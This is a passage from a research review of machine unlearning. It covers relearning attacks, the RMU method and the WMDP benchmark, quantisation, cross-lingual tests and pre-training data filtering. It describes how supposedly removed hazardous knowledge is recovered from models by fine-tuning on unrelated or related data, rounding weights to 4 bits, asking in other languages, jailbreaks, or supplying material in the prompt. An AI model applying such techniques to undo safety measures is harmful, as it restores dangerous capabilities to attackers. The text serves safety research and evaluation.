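In Lee and colleagues' attack, the attacker trains on the forbidden material itself. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found cases where this isn't necessary. They studied image classifiers trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, mainly ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. The forget set had 500 images. The attacker had the altered weights, all the retained images and from 0 to 100 of the forgotten images, and the team measured accuracy on the forgotten images the attacker didn't have.

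Siddiqui and colleagues concentrated on atypical images, which networks tend to get wrong unless they have trained on them. A network retrained without the atypical aeroplanes labelled about 50% of them correctly. If the forget set consists of typical aeroplanes, a retrained network still labels them almost perfectly, because it has seen thousands of similar ones. The same is true of aeroplanes picked at random, since most are typical, so neither set can show whether a network has forgotten anything.

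Several unlearning methods lowered the original network's accuracy on the forgotten images to about the same 50%. The team then fine-tuned these networks on only the retained images, for ten passes over the data, and accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%. The retrained network stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. The methods that failed included SCRUB, which pushes the network's outputs on the forgotten images away from the original's, and Circuit Breakers, which does the same to its internal representations. TAR, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, added no resistance when the team applied it on top of them.

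Training on other images plausibly restores accuracy on the forgotten ones because unlearning moved the network only a short way from its original weights, which were a good solution for the whole dataset. The move was large enough to ruin performance on the forgotten images and slightly worsen it on the rest. Training on the retained images would repair the slight damage, and the easiest repair would lead back toward the original weights. This fits one of the team's side experiments, in which forgotten accuracy recovered less when they replaced the retained images with test images, which the original network had never trained on. The choice of other images mattered much less when the training set also included 100 forgotten images.

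### Distance and barriers

If networks relearn because they are still close to the original solution, then networks farther from it should resist relearning more. Siddiqui and colleagues measured distance in two ways. One was L2 distance, the straight-line distance between two networks in a space with one dimension per weight. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights.

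To test two networks for linear mode connectivity, one mixes their weights in varying proportions and measures the accuracy of each resulting network. For a number t between 0 and 1, the mixed weights are (1 − t) × the original network's + t × the altered network's. If accuracy stays high from t = 0 to t = 1, the two networks are linearly connected, and one can think of them as sitting in the same valley of the loss. If accuracy collapses along the way, there is a barrier between them.

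A barrier separated the retrained network from the original, even though both had started from the same random weights. There was no barrier between the original and SCRUB's network, or between the original and many of the others. Networks treated with SCRUB, Circuit Breakers or random relabelling of the forget set had also moved only a small L2 distance from the original. Networks treated with two methods that penalise large weights during fine-tuning had moved further and were separated from the original by barriers, and they resisted relearning somewhat better.

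The team then built methods that aim for separation directly. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the network on retained images. Weight Dist Reg fine-tunes on retained images while rewarding distance from the original weights. CBFT raises the error at the midpoint between the two networks to create a barrier. On CIFAR-10, the first two methods were much more resistant than any earlier method. CBFT produced the highest barrier but a fairly small distance, and was less resistant, so Siddiqui and colleagues consider L2 distance the better predictor of resistance.

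They also found that the methods most resistant to relearning had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. When they moved to ResNet-34, which has about twice as many weights, and kept the old settings, Weight Dist Reg became susceptible to relearning. They suspect the settings were the cause, and they may well be right, but a developer still can't run the method and assume that it worked.

Weight Distortion resembles Koloskova and colleagues' certified procedure without the scaling and capping, so the noise has to mask the whole gap between the original network and a retrained one. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 can mask an L2 gap of about 0.005, and two networks with a barrier between them are surely much further apart than that. So the resistance Siddiqui and colleagues measured is real, but it comes with no useful certificate.

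### Far from the original is not near the retrained model

Siddiqui and colleagues' predictor is the distance between a model's weights and the original's. A large distance doesn't show that the weights are close to a retrained model's, because a network can move away from the original in any direction. A network also doesn't have to end up near a particular retrained model to relearn as slowly as it does. Lee and colleagues' randomly initialised student relearned as slowly as the oracle, although nothing in its training pulled its weights towards the oracle's.

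Wang's shuffle of hidden units showed that a large distance between two networks' weights need not mean their outputs differ, and a network with two hidden units shows that the same is true of a barrier. Each unit multiplies the input x by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by an outgoing weight. The network adds the two results. In this example, both weights of the first unit are 1 and both weights of the second are −1. Only the first unit is active for positive x and only the second for negative x, and the output is x in both cases.

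Swapping the units changes each of the four weights by 2, so the L2 distance between the original and swapped networks is 4, twice the norm of the original weights. At the midpoint between them, all four weights are zero and the network outputs only zeros, so there is also a barrier. The networks are far apart by both measures, but they compute the same function. They will still do so after any ordinary fine-tuning, because each unit receives the same updates it would have received in its old position. A developer could shuffle a network this way, report a large distance and a barrier, and leave a relearning attack exactly as effective as before.

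Other weight changes that preserve a model's function are less neutral than a shuffle. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that rescaling certain weights leaves every output the same but changes how fast a model relearns. Measuring the distance from the original weights doesn't distinguish this rescaling from a shuffle.

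None of the methods Siddiqui and colleagues compared shuffled units. Among methods that change weights only by fine-tuning, weight distance might still be a decent guide. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and measured how much of a forgotten answer an attacker could extract before and after fine-tuning. Some of their results for Llama-3.2-3B are below, with the rise in extraction averaged over three attacks. Extraction and usefulness both run from 0 to 1.

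| Method | L2 distance from original | Usefulness on other questions | Rise in extraction after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | not reported | 0.658 | 0.016 |
| NPO (trains against the forgotten answers) | 1.5 | 0.663 | 0.106 |
| RMU | 1.5 | 0.664 | 0.284 |
| Selective pruning (removes units active on forgotten text) | 192 | 0.589 | 0.204 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning, Chen and colleagues' own method | 182 | 0.499 | 0.049 |

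NPO and RMU moved the model's weights the same distance, but almost three times as much of the unlearned knowledge was recovered from the RMU model as from the NPO model. Selective pruning moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as NPO did, and twice as much knowledge was recovered from its model as from NPO's.

Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between distance and recovery under the strongest attack was −0.36, where −1 would mean the models that moved further always recovered less. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in twenty. The correlation weakened to −0.10 without the models made by Chen and colleagues' own method, and it was positive for the 3B models.

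They also added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, moving them about as far as the pruning method had. The noisy model's accuracy on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge was 56%, against 58% for the original, and fine-tuning on harmless data then lowered it slightly. Someone looking only at distance and recovery would have called this model robustly unlearned, even though an attack had little to recover because the noise had removed almost none of the knowledge.

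Chen and colleagues' alternative predictor rises if the altered weights matter more for forgotten text than for retained text, and falls if they matter less. They reason that a training step changes a weight in proportion to the signal it receives. Weights that receive a signal only from forgotten text will hardly change when an attacker trains on something else, so edits to those weights survive. The score had a correlation of −0.78 with recovery, and −0.74 when their own method's models were excluded. This is still only a correlation, and the reasoning weakens once the attacker has some of the forgotten text, as they acknowledge.

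### Suppressed or removed

Lee and colleagues interpret their results as showing that fine-tuning a model towards certain outputs hides a capability but leaves it in the weights. In a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee argues that networks don't store capabilities in separate parts, so removing one means rebuilding structure that supports many others, and no low-compute method is likely to do that. In Lee's view, enough damage to the weights is necessary for robust removal but not sufficient. Lee concedes that there is no formal argument for this. The experiments provide quite good support for the claim that fine-tuning hides capabilities, but the claim about low-compute methods is a guess based on the failure of those tried so far.

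"Removed" is also a relative term. Lee and colleagues' attacker is strong enough that even the arithmetic oracle, which had never trained on multiplication or division, reached about 50% under attack. A relearning test can therefore show at most that a model takes as long to learn the skill as one that never had it. An attacker with less data or patience might also fail against a model whose skill was only suppressed. Suppression could be good enough against such an attacker, as Lee acknowledges in the essay.

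The two clean comparisons use language models with at most 300 million weights and image classifiers with about 11 million, and the most striking result depends on atypical images. A developer who deleted 500 random photographs from a classifier would see no such effect, because a retrained classifier would classify most of them correctly anyway. For the large language models that people use, nobody has a retrained copy for comparison, so researchers have to rely on the relearning attack alone.

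## Removing hazardous knowledge from language models

Developers usually use a test score to judge whether a large language model has forgotten something. For hazardous knowledge, the usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it along with an unlearning method called RMU, which lowered WMDP scores almost to chance. Later experiments found most of the knowledge still in the weights, although RMU's promoters had taken the low scores to mean that it was gone.

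### The test and the method

*The WMDP Benchmark*, as published at a conference, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, down from 4,157 when WMDP was first released. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Because a public test shouldn't contain dangerous information, experts wrote questions about the precursors and components of hazardous knowledge and about topics close to it. They also held back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to release. One model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive ones.

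A program reads the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and counts the most probable letter as its choice, without having the model write an answer. The headline score therefore reflects only which of the four letters is most probable for one phrasing of each question.

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes to the next layer. It picks one fairly early layer and fine-tunes the model to minimise

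(average of ‖h − c·u‖² over hazardous text) + α × (average of ‖h − h₀‖² over ordinary text).

Here h is the altered model's activations at the chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards large, meaningless values that later layers can't process. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text as they were. In an earlier version, called CUT, Li and colleagues steered the activations towards what they hoped was a novice's way of representing the subject, but they found that the effect came from the size of the push and that its direction hardly mattered.

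The hazardous text came from biology papers and code repositories, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. The team didn't try to remove hazardous chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

| Model | Biology, before and after RMU | Cybersecurity, before and after | General knowledge (MMLU), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
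| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Three older methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B, leaving biology accuracy between 44% and 60% and removing more general knowledge. But RMU also lowered Yi-34B's accuracy on neighbouring subjects, from 57% to 22% on introductory virology and from 84% to 46% on computer security. A model retrained without the hazardous papers would presumably still know some introductory virology, so RMU probably doesn't reproduce a retrained model's outputs, let alone its weights.

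The RMU formula does not reward erasing facts. RMU updates only the chosen layer (the seventh in Zephyr-7B) and the two before it, so all later layers keep their original weights. The result is similar to the lockpicking model with the shut gate, except that this gate shuts only when the text looks hazardous.

### How the score became a claim about weights

The launch announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, drew the contrast most strongly, saying that existing safeguards teach a model to suppress or refuse, whereas unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". It cited the near-chance score and a failed jailbreak as evidence. AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* likewise presented the benchmark as a way for developers to remove harmful information from their models.

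Li and colleagues had run two tests that go beyond the score. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially. They also ran an automated jailbreak search on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The search jailbroke the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, but the RMU version was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

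The probe result is weak evidence for this, because a probe can find only what reaches the activations. If RMU fills the activations with noise at the seventh layer, the probes will find little, regardless of what the later layers' weights still encode. Two prompts are also a very small sample. According to *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), other researchers soon jailbroke RMU models with hand-crafted attacks, although the models resisted many automated ones.

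The WMDP paper concedes that its unlearning method, RMU, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since only three layers change, and an appendix reports that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity texts restored the lost score. Li and colleagues set this aside because they were defending against people who reach the model through a provider's service, and the provider can always apply unlearning after any fine-tuning. Their experiments support a claim about the model's outputs for people who can only send queries. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still measures forgetting by the score, judging its new method by whether WMDP accuracy falls below RMU's.

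### Testing with independent facts

Deeb and Roger proposed a test of the claim about weights, based on a definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and someone then removes this fact. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after removal should look no different, apart from the usual randomness of training. Formally, the mutual information between the final weights and the answer should be zero, which means that nobody could use the weights to do better than guessing.

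Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they estimate it with an attack:

1. The experimenter collects facts that the model knows and that are independent of one another, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest.
2. The developer applies the unlearning method to all of them.
3. The experimenter fine-tunes the altered model on four-fifths of the facts and tests it on the remaining fifth.

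If the facts are independent, training on some of them can't teach the model the others, so any held-out facts it recovers must already have been in the weights. In an ordinary relearning attack, the model may be learning the material again, and it is hard to decide how fast it must relearn to show that the knowledge was never removed. Independence also lets the experimenter train for longer without invalidating the test. Deeb and Roger checked the assumption with invented birthdays. After training on some of the birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them before reached at most 31% accuracy on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

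The test mainly used Llama 3 8B and three kinds of real knowledge: the years of twentieth-century events, school and university subjects, and a version of WMDP filtered to remove questions that shared information. It covered three unlearning methods: RMU, one that trains against the correct text while training normally on other text, and one that trains on wrong answers. The recovery rate was the altered model's accuracy on the held-out facts after the attack, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. It was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%.

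The recovery rate doesn't subtract correct guesses, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge returned. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is still roughly four-fifths of the way from chance back to the original score. The forgotten years still largely came back when the pair applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, so the need to keep the model useful doesn't explain the recovery.

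The results were different for invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a recent round of fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%, about what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would get, assuming the original model knew nearly all of them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning embeds facts less deeply than pre-training does, and they warn that benchmarks built on newly taught facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. TOFU, which uses invented authors, is such a benchmark.

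A failed attack doesn't prove that the information was removed, because if a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some might not uncover the others. To test how much this matters, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still held the information. They taught it birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some people's birthdays and not others'. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%. So the test can detect quite selective hiding, at least in this artificial case. It doesn't apply to skills such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent pieces.

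### Related text and similar sentences

A few months earlier, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, had found that fine-tuning can restore a model's answers even when the training material contains none of the removed facts. They applied several unlearning methods to small open models, then fine-tuned them on general, publicly available information about the same subjects, after checking that it didn't directly answer the test questions. A second model graded the written answers to 70 WMDP questions on a scale of 1 to 10. In one set of runs, Zephyr-7B averaged 5.9 before unlearning, 1 to 1.7 after unlearning, depending on the method, and 5.1 to 5.2 after fine-tuning.

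Related text may teach a model something, or at least restore its fluency on the subject, and a grader may reward that. Hu and colleagues' numbers are therefore harder to interpret than Deeb and Roger's, though the two results agree. Hu and colleagues also ran a toy experiment that is easier to interpret. They trained a model on lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, made it unlearn them, and then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them. "Mark" came back in 100% of the tests when the pair had occurred seven times per list, 23% when it had occurred three times, and 0% when it had occurred once.

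Hu and colleagues easily restored the multiple-choice accuracy of a model treated with RMU, but couldn't get it to complete sentences properly. A recovered WMDP score therefore doesn't show that a model has become useful to an attacker, just as a low score doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that a later benchmark, BLUR, had made an unfair comparison when it seemed to confirm the natural explanation, that related subject matter helps the model recover the knowledge. BLUR's more relevant training sets were often larger and so gave the model more updates, and recovery sometimes peaked partway through training, when it wasn't measured. With equal numbers of steps and the best score from each run, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On a Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text restored the knowledge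 about as well as text about Harry Potter.

They then used TOFU to separate the effect of topic from that of sentence form. The model had to forget the full names of ten invented authors. One training set contained other questions about the same authors and included their names. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test. The second set restored the forgotten names far more reliably. For one method, after 50 unlearning steps, the second set restored the names within a few updates, while the first restored none.

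Answers in TOFU repeat stock phrases like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed these words more than the names. This appears to be why any text that restores the phrase can bring back the name. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the training suppressed the stock words and the names about equally, and after 50 steps of unlearning the names no longer came back. The model also kept more of its other knowledge.

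This evidence is good for TOFU, whose questions are unusually uniform and whose facts the model learned only recently. It is weaker for WMDP, because BLUR's three training sets differ only slightly in their similarity to the WMDP questions (0.22, 0.21 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1) and also differ in topic. Still, a provider that offers fine-tuning and screens customers' data only for forbidden subjects could miss material that undoes its unlearning.

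### Rounding the weights

Unlearned knowledge can sometimes be recovered without further training. People routinely quantise models, storing their weights at lower precision to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested how this affects unlearned models, using news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Across the methods that tried to preserve general ability, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after quantisation to 4 bits. Quantisation to 8 bits changed little.

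Unlearning methods make small changes to the weights in order to keep the model useful, and coarse rounding erases many of these changes. Rounding to N bits replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a step size. The step size is the largest weight in the group divided by 2^(N−1), so if the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits both values round to 0, which erases the change, but at 8 bits they round to different values.

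Unlike most work on language models, this study had a comparison model fine-tuned without the forget set, though its pretraining data may have included it. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely each model's continuations of the novels match the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent, with a penalty for drifting on other text | 13.0 | 75.6 |
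| Unlearned by NPO, with the same penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 |

At full precision, this score barely distinguishes the unlearned models from the one trained without the novels. After the weights are rounded, it separates them completely, and whoever rounds them may not be trying to recover anything. This matters for closed models too, because a provider might test a model at full precision and then serve a compressed copy to save money.

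Zhang and colleagues tried larger changes, confined to the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten text. With gradient ascent, this cut the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4. But the method was very sensitive to its settings, and one variant destroyed the model's performance on tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge. Their main experiments didn't include RMU, whose changes may survive rounding better or worse.

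### What "unlearning" should mean

Yoon, Jun and No think that much of this confusion comes from the word "unlearning". They argue that researchers should use it only when they mean making a model equivalent to one retrained without a specified set of data. Someone who wants a model not to help with weapons has a policy in mind rather than a set of data, and must decide whether that policy covers only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. Yoon, Jun and No would describe methods for carrying out such a policy as suppression, editing, refusal or obfuscation, and they classify RMU as obfuscation.

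They apply the same distinction to the four main benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Compares with a retrained model? |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Whether the probabilities given to right and wrong answers about invented authors match a retrained model's | Yes, though later papers often drop the comparison |
| MUSE | Verbatim recall, knowledge and privacy leakage, for news and books | For privacy leakage; for the other two, lower simply counts as better |
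| RWKU | How well suppression of real-world knowledge holds up under varied and adversarial questions | No |
| WMDP | Whether accuracy on hazard questions has fallen | No |

On this reading, RMU's WMDP result shows that it suppressed a capability, but is not evidence about whether the resulting model is equivalent to one retrained without the hazardous data. The distinction also matters for requests that aren't about forgetting facts. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning without permission and is then told to remove it. The model could refuse every problem in that dataset while keeping the general skill it gained. It would pass a test on the original problems, but a model retrained without the dataset might lack the skill.

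Yoon, Jun and No accept that qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" would be a reasonable compromise, provided each has its own standard of evidence. This compromise seems more realistic, since the broad use of "unlearning" is well established. The table is useful whichever term people adopt, because it shows which comparison is missing.

### When suppression is enough

If users can only send queries, a developer may need only to prevent hazardous answers rather than remove the underlying knowledge, since knowledge that no query can elicit does no harm. This can still hold when customers fine-tune the model through the provider's service, because the provider can apply RMU again after each customer's training and before serving the result. Deeb and Roger note that removal is a stronger property than safety strictly requires, and Yoon, Jun and No agree that non-disclosure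 is often a sufficient goal.

This argument is fairly strong for hazardous knowledge because, as in the Spiderman case, even exact retraining wouldn't guarantee safe outputs. But it supports only suppression that works on every query a user might send, and a near-chance WMDP score measures performance on a far narrower set of queries. The hand-crafted jailbreaks of RMU models needed no access to the weights.

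Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, distinguish behavioural forgetting from inaccessibility. Behavioural forgetting means that a model appears to have forgotten information on a particular set of test questions. The information is inaccessible only if nobody can recover it by any of a stated range of routes, such as paraphrase, translation, adversarial prompts or further training. They tested translation, which any user can try. Using the TOFU questions in several languages, they removed the facts in one language and tested the model in the others.

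The scores below are p-values for Llama 3, from a test that compares the altered model's answers with those of a model that never learned the facts. TOFU counts the forgetting as successful when the score is above 0.1, meaning the test shows no clear difference.

| Language of the questions | Facts removed in English | Facts removed in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 (pass) | 0.002 (fail) |
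| Spanish | 0.197 (pass) | 0.00004 (fail) |
| Italian | 0.249 (pass) | 0.0000009 (fail) |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 (pass) | 0.090 (fail) |
| Hindi | 0.040 (fail) | 0.154 (pass) |

The results also depended on the script. After removal in English, Aya 23, a multilingual model, passed when the questions were in Hindi or Chinese written in Latin letters but failed when they were in the native scripts. Lizzo and Heck trace this to the weights, where the languages seem to share one component for the facts and each have a smaller one of their own. Removing the shared component caused forgetting in every language, while removing a language's own component mainly affected that language.

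The study describes the failures as information remaining accessible, which goes a little beyond the measurements. A failed test shows that the model's answers differ from the reference model's, and either leftover knowledge or damage to the model can cause that difference. In the study's comparison of methods, gradient ascent made Llama 3 useless and gave it a lower p-value than the untouched model had. Removal in English also cut Llama 3's usefulness in Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28, so some of the Hindi failure may be damage. Settling this would require asking the questions in Hindi and counting the correct answers. The study also relies on one unlearning method and on invented facts.

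The results show that passing an unlearning test in one language is no evidence that a model would pass it in another. Lizzo and Heck recommend that developers who claim a model has forgotten something list the ways they tried to elicit it. For the original WMDP score, the list would contain only multiple-choice questions in English, each asked in one way.

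## Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

RMU tries to suppress knowledge already in the weights. A developer can instead remove hazardous documents before training, so that the model never learns from them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. The filtered models did worse on hazard questions and still lagged behind the unfiltered model after long fine-tuning on the missing subject. Rosati and colleagues have since argued that this resistance to fine-tuning may depend on how the weights happen to be scaled.

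### The filter and its cost

The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers that accompany the WMDP test. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 91% of them.
2. A classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and decides which to keep.

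Building the keyword search and the classifier and running them over all the training text took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. The "strong filter" skips the classifier and discards every document the keyword search flags, about 8% of documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage with more academic text. The "weak filter" adds the classifier in the final stage and removes only 5% of documents there.

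The keyword search caught 98% of the hazardous papers in a labelled test set. It also flagged much harmless text, because its keyword list included terms as broad as "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses". In a more varied test set, more than half of the flagged documents were harmless.

### What the filtered models know

Before comparing the models, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. Three other language models, shown only the four answer options, all answered 405 of the questions correctly. The team therefore also reported scores without those 405 questions. In a separate test, they showed the model only the question and measured the probability it assigned to each answer.

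| Model | All biology questions | Without guessable questions | Options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Chance is 25% in every column, so the filtered models score at chance only when they can't see the options. Their points above chance may come from knowledge that the filter missed or from better guessing. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests doesn't seem to explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, because extra practice on such questions raised both sets of scores by about two points.

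The unfiltered model was fairly weak. The team trained it only until it passed 50% on the biology questions, while other open models of similar size score between 61% and 72%. A stronger model might lose more general ability from filtering, or might be better able to work out what was removed.

### Fine-tuning and open-book questions

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the papers used to write the WMDP test questions. Each run had 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens, or two passes over 24,453 papers. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Scores recovered after much less training in models protected with Circuit Breakers instead of filtering. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid Circuit Breakers but didn't raise the filtered models' hazard scores.

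In its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI counts a model as tamper-resistant if its hazard scores stay below the unfiltered model's after the attack, and doesn't expect filtering to withstand an attack with unlimited good data. Casper went further in a University of Oxford press statement, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim is too strong, because the model's hazard scores rose during the attack.

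An attack of this size also takes little compute: about 17 hours on two chips, compared with about 15,600 chip-hours to train one of the models. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, but argue that attackers will have more trouble finding good data. WMDP's tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material may be harder to assemble. Their argument is plausible for an amateur, but less so for a state laboratory that already has the relevant papers.

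The main weakness the team reports is that the filtered models can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. Anyone who can send queries can supply it, without any fine-tuning. The team had another model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the hazardous papers. The filtered models were close to chance on these questions, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit Breakers made the models fail these open-book questions too, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning followed by open-book questions.

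Filtering may also work less well for behaviour that doesn't depend on specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models were only slightly harder than unfiltered ones to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and they were more susceptible to examples of compliance in the prompt. The team suspects that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a filter can find, while a model can learn to be rude or to comply from almost any part of the data.

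### How close this comes to retraining

Filtering avoids retraining for every deletion request because the developer decides what to leave out before training the model once. If the forget set is defined as the documents the filter removed, the filtered model is equivalent to one retrained without them, so ε and δ are both zero and no certification is needed. If the forget set is defined as everything that teaches hazardous biology, the claim that the model was trained without it is only approximate, because the filter misses some papers and other documents may contain the same facts. The developer can choose the easier definition and still truthfully say that the model was never trained on the forget set.

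This is still the closest match to the retraining standard at this scale. The filtered models have more than twenty times as many weights as the largest model Lee and colleagues retrained for their experiments with student models matched on outputs. Because the team released both filtered and unfiltered models, other researchers can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered one and compare the result with a model that was never trained on the documents.

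Even an exactly retrained model may learn the missing subject quickly under attack. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how quickly, using medicine as the subject to remove. They filtered out the most medical fifth of their training text, then fine-tuned the resulting models on medical papers until their prediction error on unseen papers matched an unfiltered model's. A filtered model with about a billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. One with 113 million weights had needed 130,000, so resistance didn't grow with size. (Adding a trained-in defence during pre-training raised the larger model's figure about twentyfold.)

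The two studies used different measures, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens. A model can reduce its average error on medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, while many WMDP questions require a particular fact. Glarou and Jaggi also used smaller models and chose the learning rate that worked best for the attacker on each one. Filtering can evidently look weak or strong depending on what the attacker has to recover.

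### Mutual information

Rosati and colleagues ask whether a developer could skip such tests and infer resistance from the absence of information. They use mutual information, the measure behind Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. For two random quantities A and B, it is the sum over all pairs of values a and b of

P(a, b) × log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

The mutual information between A and B is zero exactly when they are independent. Suppose a fact is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and someone tries to read it off a weight. The mutual information is 1 bit if the weight always matches the fact, about 0.19 bits if it matches three times in four, and zero if it matches half the time.

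For filtering, the relevant measure is the mutual information between the hazardous dataset, treated as a random draw, and the trained weights. If the developer removes the whole dataset and nothing else in the training depends on it, the weights are independent of it, so the mutual information is zero. The weights may still contain a lot of information about the subject from other documents. Rosati and colleagues also consider a stricter condition, in which the model's internal representation of an input contains no information about the correct answer.

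They prove that neither condition guarantees slow relearning. Any reversible transformation of the weights leaves the mutual information unchanged, because someone who knows the transformation can undo it. But some of these transformations change how fast the model learns. A guarantee based only on mutual information therefore has to hold for the fastest-learning version of the model, and may be useless.

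### Why rescaling changes learning

Suppose a network uses two weights, a and b, only through their product. Multiplying a by 8 and dividing b by 8 leaves the product and every output the same. Gradient descent, however, adjusts the weights separately. If g is the slope of the error with respect to the product, the slope for a is g × b and the slope for b is g × a. A small step of size η therefore changes the product by about −ηg(a² + b²). At a = b = 1, a² + b² is 2. At a = 8 and b = 1/8, it is about 64, so the same step size moves the product about 32 times as far.

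Language models contain pairs like this in their attention layers, which let a model draw on earlier words in the text. The model multiplies a "query" by a "key" to set how much each word counts. Anyone with the weights can multiply all the query weights by a number α and divide all the key weights by α, in one pass over the file. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but alters how fine-tuning proceeds.

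A model with two weights, a and b, shows how much this sort of hidden difference can matter. Its output is f(x) = abx, where x is either 1 or −1, and the skill to recover is f(x) = x. The error is ½(abx − x)², which equals ½(ab − 1)² because x² = 1. The slope of the error is (ab − 1)b with respect to a and (ab − 1)a with respect to b. A training step of size 1 subtracts each slope from its weight.

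| Starting weights (a, b) | Output | Slopes for a and b | Weights after one step | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | always 0 | −1 and 0 | (1, 1) | x |
| (0, 0) | always 0 | 0 and 0 | (0, 0) | always 0 |

Both starting models always output zero, so their outputs contain no information about the right answer. One recovers the skill completely in a single step, while the other never moves, however long the attacker trains it. (No rescaling turns (0, 1) into (0, 0), so this example shows more generally that equal outputs and equal information can go with very different learning speeds.)

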